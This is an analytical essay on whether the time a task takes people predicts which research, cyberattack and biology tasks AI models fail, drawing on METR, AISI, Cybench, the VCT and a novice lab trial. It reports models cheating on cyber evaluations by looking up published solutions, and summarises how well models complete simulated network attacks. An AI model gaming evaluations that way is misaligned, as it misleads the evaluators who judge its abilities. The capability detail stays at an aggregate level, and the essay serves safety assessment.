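The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in actual research. Using OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google, he found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI result is after he adjusted the figures upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools.

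He compared these with estimates from a rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities. The estimates were roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's.

Naam blames the way people build benchmarks, which need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed and so leave out the messy ones. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, makes the same point about real workplaces, where goals change halfway through and colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well. METR acknowledges that models score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

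Much of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR's human times describe skilled people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's may describe researchers who know their own code. Naam mentions METR's view that this could make up to a tenfold difference. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Adjusting for that would reduce a 33-fold gap to between roughly twofold and sevenfold, which is still a considerable overstatement.

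Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. This depends heavily on the choice of 80%. We can fit the success curve to OpenAI's two bands, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
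| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly changes. Both are calculated from the same four success rates. They differ because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. This may be because many of the agents' remaining failures on short tasks have little to do with length. The table only illustrates how much the threshold matters, because it is based on only four success rates and the 80% horizons lie far outside the bands used to calculate them.

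Changes in what researchers delegate could also distort the trend. OpenAI cautions that staff may hand over a different mix of tasks as models improve. If they delegate harder work within each band of human time, success rates will rise more slowly than the models' abilities. But researchers may also avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail, which would make the agents look better than they are.

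### Research can speed up while agents fail

The best reply to Naam is that AI may greatly accelerate research even if its time horizons on real work are short. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, is the most direct evidence. According to 80,000 Hours, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

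This conclusion is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours says METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause.

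Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold of two years' progress in one year. After METR's assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR interpreted the evidence as showing that they already had. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Cotra and also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

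An unreliable agent can still save a researcher time. Suppose a task takes a researcher *t* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes *c* hours. If a failed attempt is worthless, the researcher spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*t* hours on average, so the agent saves time when *p* is greater than *c*/*t*. For a six-hour task with one hour of instructions and checking, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than about 17% of the time. At OpenAI's 35% success rate, the average falls from 6 hours to 4.9.

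The saving disappears if checking takes long enough, and TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct. Even so, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. When the company asked 101 of them what they would give up for three months to keep their access, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical and the respondents build the product, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

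### What a failed long research task shows

If a developer reports that its model fails most research tasks that take a person a week, even with good elicitation, that is good evidence that the model would also fail most longer tasks of the same kind, because in OpenAI's data the odds of success fell by between a third and a half with each doubling of human time. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work, since a model that can't complete a week-long task writing inference code may still be able to monitor a training run for a month.

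The failure also doesn't show that the model can't accelerate research. Researchers give agents the tasks agents do well and do the rest themselves, so the model only needs to be good at enough of the work to save them time. An argument that the model can't accelerate research should therefore rely on how fast research goes with the model's help, which METR tried to measure at Anthropic.

Fully automated research is different, since no person would choose the questions or reject bad results. Failures on judgement tasks are better evidence here than failures on long tasks, even if people find the judgement tasks quick. But these failures leave only a small margin if the best models are already "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. It is also hard to say how long that margin will last. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish,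 so evaluators can't project them six months ahead as METR did with its software horizons.

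## Cyberattack tasks

Breaking into a computer system is largely a software skill, and a computer can check whether the break-in worked. We might therefore expect the time a task takes humans to predict model failures on cyber tasks about as well as it does on METR's software tasks. Evaluators mostly use capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges.

Capture-the-flag challenges, the break-in exercises from the first section, usually test a single skill each, such as finding a flaw in a website and using it to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. Companies, universities and clubs run contests in which teams try to solve as many as they can. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. The solver has to carry out a whole attack on it, and each step depends on earlier ones.

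### How long the tasks take people

Contests record when each team submits a flag, so the easiest measure of human time to obtain is first-solve time, the time the fastest team took. Organisers also assign points to each challenge, but they do this before anyone has tried it, which is why *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) preferred first-solve time.

First-solve time is the fastest team's time, so it depends on who entered the contest. Suppose 100 teams attempt a challenge, their times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a team one standard deviation faster than average takes half as long. The fastest team will typically need less than a fifth of the average team's time. With 1,000 teams, the fastest will need about a tenth, so the same challenge will look about 40% shorter in the larger contest. The gap between the fastest team and the average one varies from contest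 to contest, which matters for premise 2 because it can change the order of difficulty. A constant gap would not. Teams also choose what to work on first, so a challenge that everyone leaves until last gets a long first-solve time even if it is easy.

Evaluators can instead time professionals on each task, which is expensive, or ask experts to estimate how long it would take. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does both. It also grades its challenges by the experience they require. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses four levels: technical non-expert (for example, a data analyst), apprentice (one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten). The apprentice level resembles the limit in Goemans and colleagues' example of an inability argument.

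### Cybench and the 11-minute limit

Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. Their first-solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that could run commands on a computer set up for security work, and ran it with eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Between them, the models solved 73% of the challenges with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes and none of the longer ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first-solve time is a strong indicator of how difficult a challenge is for agents. They attributed this to models lacking the insights that take experts time to reach. No model solved the hardest challenge, even with a hint that named one of the main ideas.

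The 73% combines the results of eight models. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 challenges, and the average model solved about four. More than a quarter of the short challenges were not solved by any model. So in 2024, a long first-solve time very reliably predicted that a model would fail, but models often failed the short challenges too.

The agent's design probably made the limit sharper. Each model had one attempt of at most 15 turns and saw only its last three turns and the original instructions. Such an agent would struggle with a long task however much its model knew about security. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues split each challenge into smaller questions, changed how the agent used its terminal and gave it three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got the flag on a challenge with a first-solve time of 2 hours 3 minutes. But the smaller questions acted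 as hints that the human teams never had, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

Newer models have passed the 11-minute limit. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that the best scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models were still below 25% in late 2024. The challenges' first-solve times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which would put about 11 of the 40 at or below 11 minutes. If so, at least two thirds of the challenges solved by a model scoring 82% were above the old limit. First-solve time was also a weaker predictor among the challenges that newer models could solve, where Liu and colleagues found the R² of 0.45 described earlier.

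An evaluator who used a 30-minute challenge as a proxy in 2024 would have correctly predicted that those models, with that agent, would fail the 10-hour challenges. About a year later, the best models could probably solve the 30-minute challenge, so the proxy would have given no evidence that they would fail the 10-hour ones.

### Time horizons for hacking

Sean Peters was the first of several researchers to apply METR's time-horizon method to cyberattack tasks. His *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) combined five sets of tasks, 552 in all. The shortest were commands that take an expert half a second, and the longest was a contest challenge that took 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software tasks. The cyberattack horizon had doubled about every five months.

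Only the 40 Cybench challenges had recorded human times. Peters estimated the rest, mostly with help from an AI model, and relied on it more for longer and more complex tasks. This could make human time look like a better predictor than it is. If the AI model based its estimates partly on how hard a task looked to a model, they would correlate with model difficulty even if actual human times did not. Liu and colleagues tested two newer models as estimators and found that they ranked the Cybench challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

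Peters used McFadden's pseudo-R² to measure how well the curves fit the results. It is zero if human time doesn't help predict which tasks a model passes, and one if human time predicts every result with certainty. Peters got values between 0.25 and 0.40 and calls them respectable. They can't be compared directly with the R² of about 0.8 for METR's tasks, which came from success rates averaged over many models and attempts. Even an exactly correct curve would score only about 0.54 with a slope of 0.6, tasks spread evenly from one second to 30 hours, and a model whose horizon is in the middle of that range. Human time therefore seems to have predicted results moderately well. The comparison with 0.54 is rough, because Peters had far more short tasks than long ones and gave each model only one attempt at each task.

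Peters suggested that the horizon may be short partly because the estimates relied on first-solve times from elite teams, who are probably much faster than the professionals METR timed. Peters also suggested hacking may be harder for models, because a failed attempt often gives little clue about what went wrong and a single mistake can ruin a whole chain of work.

Later results suggest that the human time estimates were a large part of the problem. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters asked for a security professional to help with them. The resulting study, by the non-profit Lyptus Research, used ten professional security practitioners (Peters, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*). It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours and found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder,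 *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

Six minutes to three hours is a thirtyfold increase, or about five doublings. The models in the two studies are only about eight months apart, enough time for one or two doublings at that rate. The remaining factor of roughly ten must come from the new human times, different tasks or better elicitation. An evaluator who relied on the six-minute figure would have greatly underestimated what models could do, as measured by the time professionals need for the same tasks.

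#### AISI's estimates

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses AISI's own collection of self-contained challenges. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) so that old and new models are comparable. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier.

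| Study | Source of human times | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | First-solve times for 40 of 552 tasks; estimates for the rest | 6 minutes at 50% (best models of mid-2025) | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Study with ten professionals | About 3 hours at 50% (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex) | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI | Over a third timed; expert estimates for the rest | 16 minutes at 80% (Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

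If success rates on AISI's tasks fall as quickly with human completion time as they do on METR's, a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success corresponds to about 80 minutes at 50% success. That is reasonably close to the three hours that Lyptus Research found for slightly later models.

AISI gives no figure for how closely AI success tracks human completion time. It calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" and says that AI struggles with some tasks that take people little time, but easily completes others that people find hard.

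The strongest models fail so few tasks that it is difficult to test whether human difficulty predicts their failures. Six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

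AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI received a stronger version of the model between its two reports, which may explain why the model failed some of these challenges but had no trouble with the longest tasks. If AISI used the same version for both results, the remaining failures were all on tasks that take people less than eight hours.

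GPT-5.5's failure on the sixth task was a failure of elicitation, because the model had the ability but ran out of tokens. Attackers have no reason to keep to AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, which exists only to make results comparable. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, and an attempt of that length cost only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at list prices.

Cheating can also distort the comparison with people. Peters restricted models' network access after catching them several times searching the web for published solutions. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model looks up the answer to a challenge that takes people ten hours, counting that as a success makes human time look like a weaker predictor of failure than it is.

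### The 32-step network attack

AISI built its ranges because even expert-level challenges test skills separately. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally good versions would produce a rise at least that large almost one time in five. But the newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in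 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since come close to completing the whole of The Last Ones.

#### Where the models stalled

The clearest stall AISI describes involved GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then got no further. AISI says it can't tell from its progress records whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

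Irregular reports that on its benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a plan that branches or recover from their own mistakes. This seems to imply that testing only individual tasks would make a model look more capable than it is, because the tests would miss these failures. Irregular instead concludes that such testing underestimates the operational risk.

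It isn't clear whether the steps where models stalled are hard for people. AISI's posts estimate the human time for the whole range but not for each step. If an expert needs 20 hours for 32 steps, the average step takes less than 40 minutes, far below the three-hour horizon that Lyptus Research found for Opus 4.6. The step that stopped a model may have been much longer than average, or it may have been an ordinary step that became difficult because the model had lost track of what it had learned earlier.

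Cooling Tower provides a better hint. This range covers operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment in places such as factories. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. Most security professionals probably have more experience with office networks than with industrial controls, so the model seems to have stalled in the part they would find more familiar. AISI pointed out that the result therefore didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, though an evaluator who knew only that it had failed an industrial range could easily have thought so. A month later, the newer version completed the range three times, which would have proved that evaluator wrong, at least for undefended systems.

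### Comparison with ordinary software tasks

In self-contained hacking challenges, as in other software work, AI models succeed less often on average when tasks take humans longer, and horizons have grown at a similar rate. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for AISI's cyber tasks. Hacking and software tasks also have definite right answers, which may be why success falls more steeply with length than on the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied.

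Time horizons are shorter for hacking than for software. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on software, four times Lyptus Research's figure for hacking. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete 39% of 20-hour tasks like The Last Ones, and a model with a three-hour horizon should complete 16%. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones. If the attempts were independent, the chance of this would be less than 1% with the longer horizon and 17% with the shorter one. But repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome, as they did on METR's software tasks. If they always did, the ten failures would count as one, and the chances would be 61% and 84%. The result therefore favours the shorter horizon but doesn't settle which one predicts better.

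However, each model that finished a range succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. This may be because a long attack can go wrong at many points, or because the ranges were at the edge of what these models could do. Either way, a few failures are weak evidence that a model can't finish a range. A model that finishes 3 attempts in 10 will fail three times in a row about a third of the time, and an attacker can keep trying.

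A task that is hard for people may not remain a barrier. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the research organisation RAND, describes tests in which people had up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. Participants still found the harder capture-the-flag challenges very difficult, even when they had some background in cybersecurity. RAND now says that users with no cyber expertise can solve all of these challenges by handing them to an AI agent.

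The evidence that success falls with human difficulty on average is about as strong for hacking as for programming, for tasks that take people up to a few hours. There is less evidence on how far individual tasks depart from this trend, because researchers have timed people on fewer hacking tasks. AISI has only six tasks above eight hours, few of which have human timings, and the best models solve them all. Arguments that models lack dangerous hacking abilities therefore now depend on cyber ranges and defended targets, where human times are mostly guesses.

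### What undefended networks leave out

AISI's ranges are easier than most real targets. The attacker starts with access to a network that contains known weaknesses. Nobody monitors the network, it lacks the usual defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

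Because of these omissions, a pass can be a false alarm, since a model that takes over an undefended network may still fail against the same network with defenders. But a model that can't take over the undefended network, even with good elicitation, also can't take over the defended version by the same route. This inference doesn't depend on premise 2, because attacking the defended network involves every step of attacking the undefended one. It does require the two networks to be otherwise alike, so it doesn't apply to a different network whose weaknesses suit the model better.

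Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that progress on defended systems can be uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets, and that its overall cyber capability was sharply higher than before. But the tests did not show it successfully attacking fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattack.

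The time a person takes on an undefended range doesn't show how hard a defended network would be to attack. A person attacking a monitored network has to work slowly, choose quieter methods and sometimes wait, so the same 32 steps might take much longer than 20 hours. A model can wait easily, but judging what a defender will notice may be the difficult part. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges. Timing experts on the defended and undefended versions would show how much harder defenders make an attack for people, and running models on both would show whether the effect on models is similar. RAND adds that defenders will have AI too, and that tests of attack alone don't measure how much it helps them.

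## Biology and chemistry tasks

Researchers can time people on nearly any software or hacking task, and a computer can usually check the result. Dangerous work in biology and chemistry is harder to put on one difficulty scale, because people find parts of it hard for unrelated reasons. Some steps require knowledge that few people have. For example, a virologist may be able to explain in one sentence why an experiment keeps failing, when nobody else nearby knows the cause. Other steps require manual skill and a trained eye, which are forms of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. A beginner who has read the instructions for using a pipette will still measure the wrong volumes at first.

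A language model can supply missing knowledge, but a person or a robot has to do the physical work. Robots are a long way from doing it alone. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model that controls a laboratory robot and can carry out several fixed procedures in simulation, but says there is a "substantial" gap between these results and a system that scientists would trust with a real experiment. The lowest of its four levels of laboratory skill, "Apprentice", includes pressing a button and opening a door. So for now, whether a laboratory step is too hard for a model mostly depends on whether a person could do it with the model's help, which varies from person to person.

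Human completion time is also not very useful for predicting which biology and chemistry tasks models fail. An expert may need only minutes to answer a question about a failed experiment, while a job that needs little attention can last for weeks because cells take days to grow no matter who looks after them.

### Questions that most virologists get wrong

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures knowledge that few people have. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety released it in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped to develop its 322 multiple-choice questions on solving practical problems in the lab. Many questions came from niche problems that the experts had met in their own experiments, and many include an image. eWeek reports that the questions cover knowledge a competent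 laboratory researcher needs, that some require deeper expertise, and that other experts checked the answers.

Experts averaged 22.1% on the test, even though they could use the internet and answered only questions matched to their fields. The table combines scores from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* with a later score from its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The last column compares each model with the experts on the questions those experts answered.

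| | Score on the VCT | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own fields | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the Codex harness | about 54% | |

Specialists averaged 22%, which suggests that the questions are hard mostly because each depends on experience that few people share. A virologist who has spent ten years on one family of viruses may never have met the problem a colleague wrote about. A model trained on papers and manuals from the whole field has this difficulty much less often. SecureBio's history of the scores fits this explanation, since the first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, before companies began training models to reason at length.

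The VCT, like the ARC Prize Foundation's games, can't show how common inversions are, because its designers chose questions that were difficult for people.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was never much use for an inability argument, because that argument needs a test that models fail. *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter, reported that all but one of the frontier models already scored above the expert average. Evaluators can treat a high score as a warning, but a low score would be difficult to interpret, since most virologists also score low and can still do virology.

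Refusals make low scores in this field even harder to interpret. When SecureBio tested an unreleased model, it found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had refused 35% to 90% of the questions on its human pathology and molecular biology tests. On the questions they answered, both did better than the unreleased model. An evaluator who counted the refusals as wrong answers would have badly underestimated both models. SecureBio therefore also tests versions of a model that its developer has not trained to refuse.

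### Routine laboratory work on paper

Biologists routinely do tasks they would not call difficult, such as reading a graph in a paper, looking up a database entry or finding a stretch of DNA in a longer sequence. LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse published in 2024, tests such tasks with multiple-choice questions. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) describe several parts of it as very difficult for the models of the time, including handling sequences and finding errors in laboratory procedures. Models have since come close to full marks or overtaken people on some parts, including planning how to join pieces of DNA, although Laurent and colleagues warn that the human scores on that part have caveats.

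LABBench2 is a more realistic replacement for LAB-Bench, with more than 1,900 tasks. For most tasks, models must write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and they often have to find the information first. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and type of task.

The models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were good at understanding a figure or table they were given. They did worse when they had to find the right figure in a whole paper, and worse still when they had to find the paper itself. Databases remained among the hardest sources, even for models with web search.

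On sequence tasks, models did worst when they had to pick out or change a particular stretch of a long sequence, and better when they had to judge the sequence as a whole. Laurent and colleagues point out that the operation may be conceptually simple, but a single wrong letter makes the answer wrong. When models could use tools, probably by running code, their scores rose substantially and the differences between them shrank.

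Whether this weakness counts as an inversion depends on who has software tools. A biologist with the usual software finds the right stretch in moments, but without it would be slow and make mistakes. An attacker can give the model the same software, so an evaluator who withholds it will underestimate what the model can do.

*BenchBench-Protocol*, by Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) at the laboratory software company Benchling, is the clearest recent test of routine laboratory judgement. The team compared published laboratory procedures with versions that scientists had adapted for their own work, then wrote 149 tasks in which a model makes or assesses such changes. Scientists with doctorates and at least three years' experience checked the tasks. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and eight other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even when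 only the best of its ten answers to each task counted, Opus 5 missed about a quarter of the marks.

Models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental results than at judging which approach an expert would think best. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute this difference to tacit knowledge. Someone could in principle write down this kind of tacit knowledge, unlike a physical skill such as a steady hand.

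GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than twice as high as specialists on questions chosen to be hard for them, yet earned less than half the marks on what Sivakumar and colleagues call a routine task for a laboratory scientist. This apparent inversion may not be real. Nobody measured how well people do on the 149 tasks, so we can't tell whether the models are bad at an easy job or average at a hard one. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks, so the scores may not apply to everyday adjustments. The marking scheme follows what one scientist did, and a second scientist who preferred another sensible change might lose marks as well.

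Only one of the 149 tasks is about chemical synthesis, so applying these results to chemical weapons would be mostly guesswork.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

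The work imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The main measure was how many participants completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

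Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table's percentages for single tasks, except growing cells, are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
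| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant (80% against 63%).

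Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest uplift is therefore most likely, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or with more than a doubling. The analysis was not part of the original plan, which is a reason to trust it less than the main comparison.

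The group with models also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the group with models. Few participants finished, but an attacker with more than eight weeks might benefit from getting further.

The trial would probably have missed a moderate effect. Its planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core sequence. At the rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence of safety. But the 95% interval for the core sequence runs only from 0.24 to 2.62, so an average uplift as large as the fivefold threshold that Vaccaro and colleagues suggested is unlikely for these participants and models.

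### What the written tests failed to predict

The novices had access to o3, which outscores 94% of virologists on the VCT, but it didn't help them much. It should have if they had mainly lacked expert answers about failed experiments. Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why o3 didn't help more.

The VCT's questions come from people who know what to ask and which details matter. A novice may not know that the cells in a flask are dying, and is less able to recognise a wrong answer. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier use of the models didn't clearly help, though the estimate is very uncertain. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what sterile technique looks like.

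Errors in the models' answers also mattered. To assemble DNA, participants had to analyse sequences and choose matching materials, and the models often got both wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. DNA assembly was also the only single task on which people with models did worse, though the difference was only two people. Tests of routine sequence work had shown the same weakness in the models, but VCT scores had not.

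The trial's largest gain in percentage points was on growing cells, even though a text model might be expected to help most with knowledge and least with manual skill. Growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for it. Such instructions don't require a rare expert's knowledge, so a weaker model that failed nearly every VCT question might have given much of the same help. An evaluator who concluded from those failures that the weaker model couldn't help a novice in a laboratory could easily have been wrong.

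Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records were also wrong, because they expected the whole workflow to be much easier for beginners than it was. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish. The trial rules out that level of success, since only 5.2% of the group with models finished, but it doesn't rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25, which lies inside its interval.

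The planners also misjudged individual steps. They had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble DNA, 53% would grow cells and 42% would produce the virus. The actual figures were 18%, 55% and 12%, so the step they expected to be easiest had less than a third of the success rate they had assumed. If experts can misjudge how hard a step is for people by this much, even after pilot tests, then premise 1 of the inability argument, that the proxy is easier for people than the threat task, is less secure in biology than it looks.

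### What the trial cannot say about 2026 models

Most models in the trial date from the first half of 2025. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored about ten points higher than o3 on the VCT. Anthropic has placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, the lower of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons.

The 2025 trial's result can't be reliably scaled up in line with benchmark scores to estimate the uplift from newer models. The trial gives one average for a mixture of models, which isn't enough to tell whether ten more points on the VCT add a lot of uplift or none. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that predicts uplift from scores on public benchmarks, so that researchers wouldn't need a new trial for every model, but fitting it requires trials with several models of different strength.

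There are reasons to expect more uplift from newer models. Sequence errors were one of the faults that held participants back, and Hong and colleagues mention biology systems released since the trial that make fewer of them. People are also becoming more used to working with AI. However, a better answer in writing may do little for a beginner who lacks manual skill. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

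The trial was also easier than a real project. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate exercises with simplified DNA work. The few who finished therefore had not shown that they could do a real project alone. The trial doesn't show how much a model would help with the parts it left out.

### Premise 2 without a common scale

For written work in biology, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to whether models fail it. Models outscored most specialists on questions that few people can answer, while models of the same generation made mistakes with sequences that a trained biologist handles routinely with software. An evaluator who used sequence handling in 2025 as a proxy for troubleshooting virology experiments would have seen the model fail and wrongly inferred that it couldn't do the troubleshooting. Better tools would have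 prevented some of the failures, but the evaluator would still have been ranking tasks by their difficulty for people, which depends on people's training and software.

For practical work, we can use the trial to test a different version of premise 2, that tasks harder for unaided novices are also harder for novices with a model. The evidence supports this version. Ranked by how many people succeeded without models, the five tasks from easiest to hardest are measuring volumes, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The order with models is the same, except that assembling DNA and producing the virus swap places, with a difference of only two people between them.

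This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because there were only five tasks and the trial's design affected their order of difficulty. Participants could attempt the virus task only after growing cells and could start the RNA task only late in the trial. More importantly, the models changed success rates so little that they could hardly have changed the order. A model that removed one barrier completely, for example by choosing the right DNA every time, could make a step that is hard for unaided novices easy for assisted ones.

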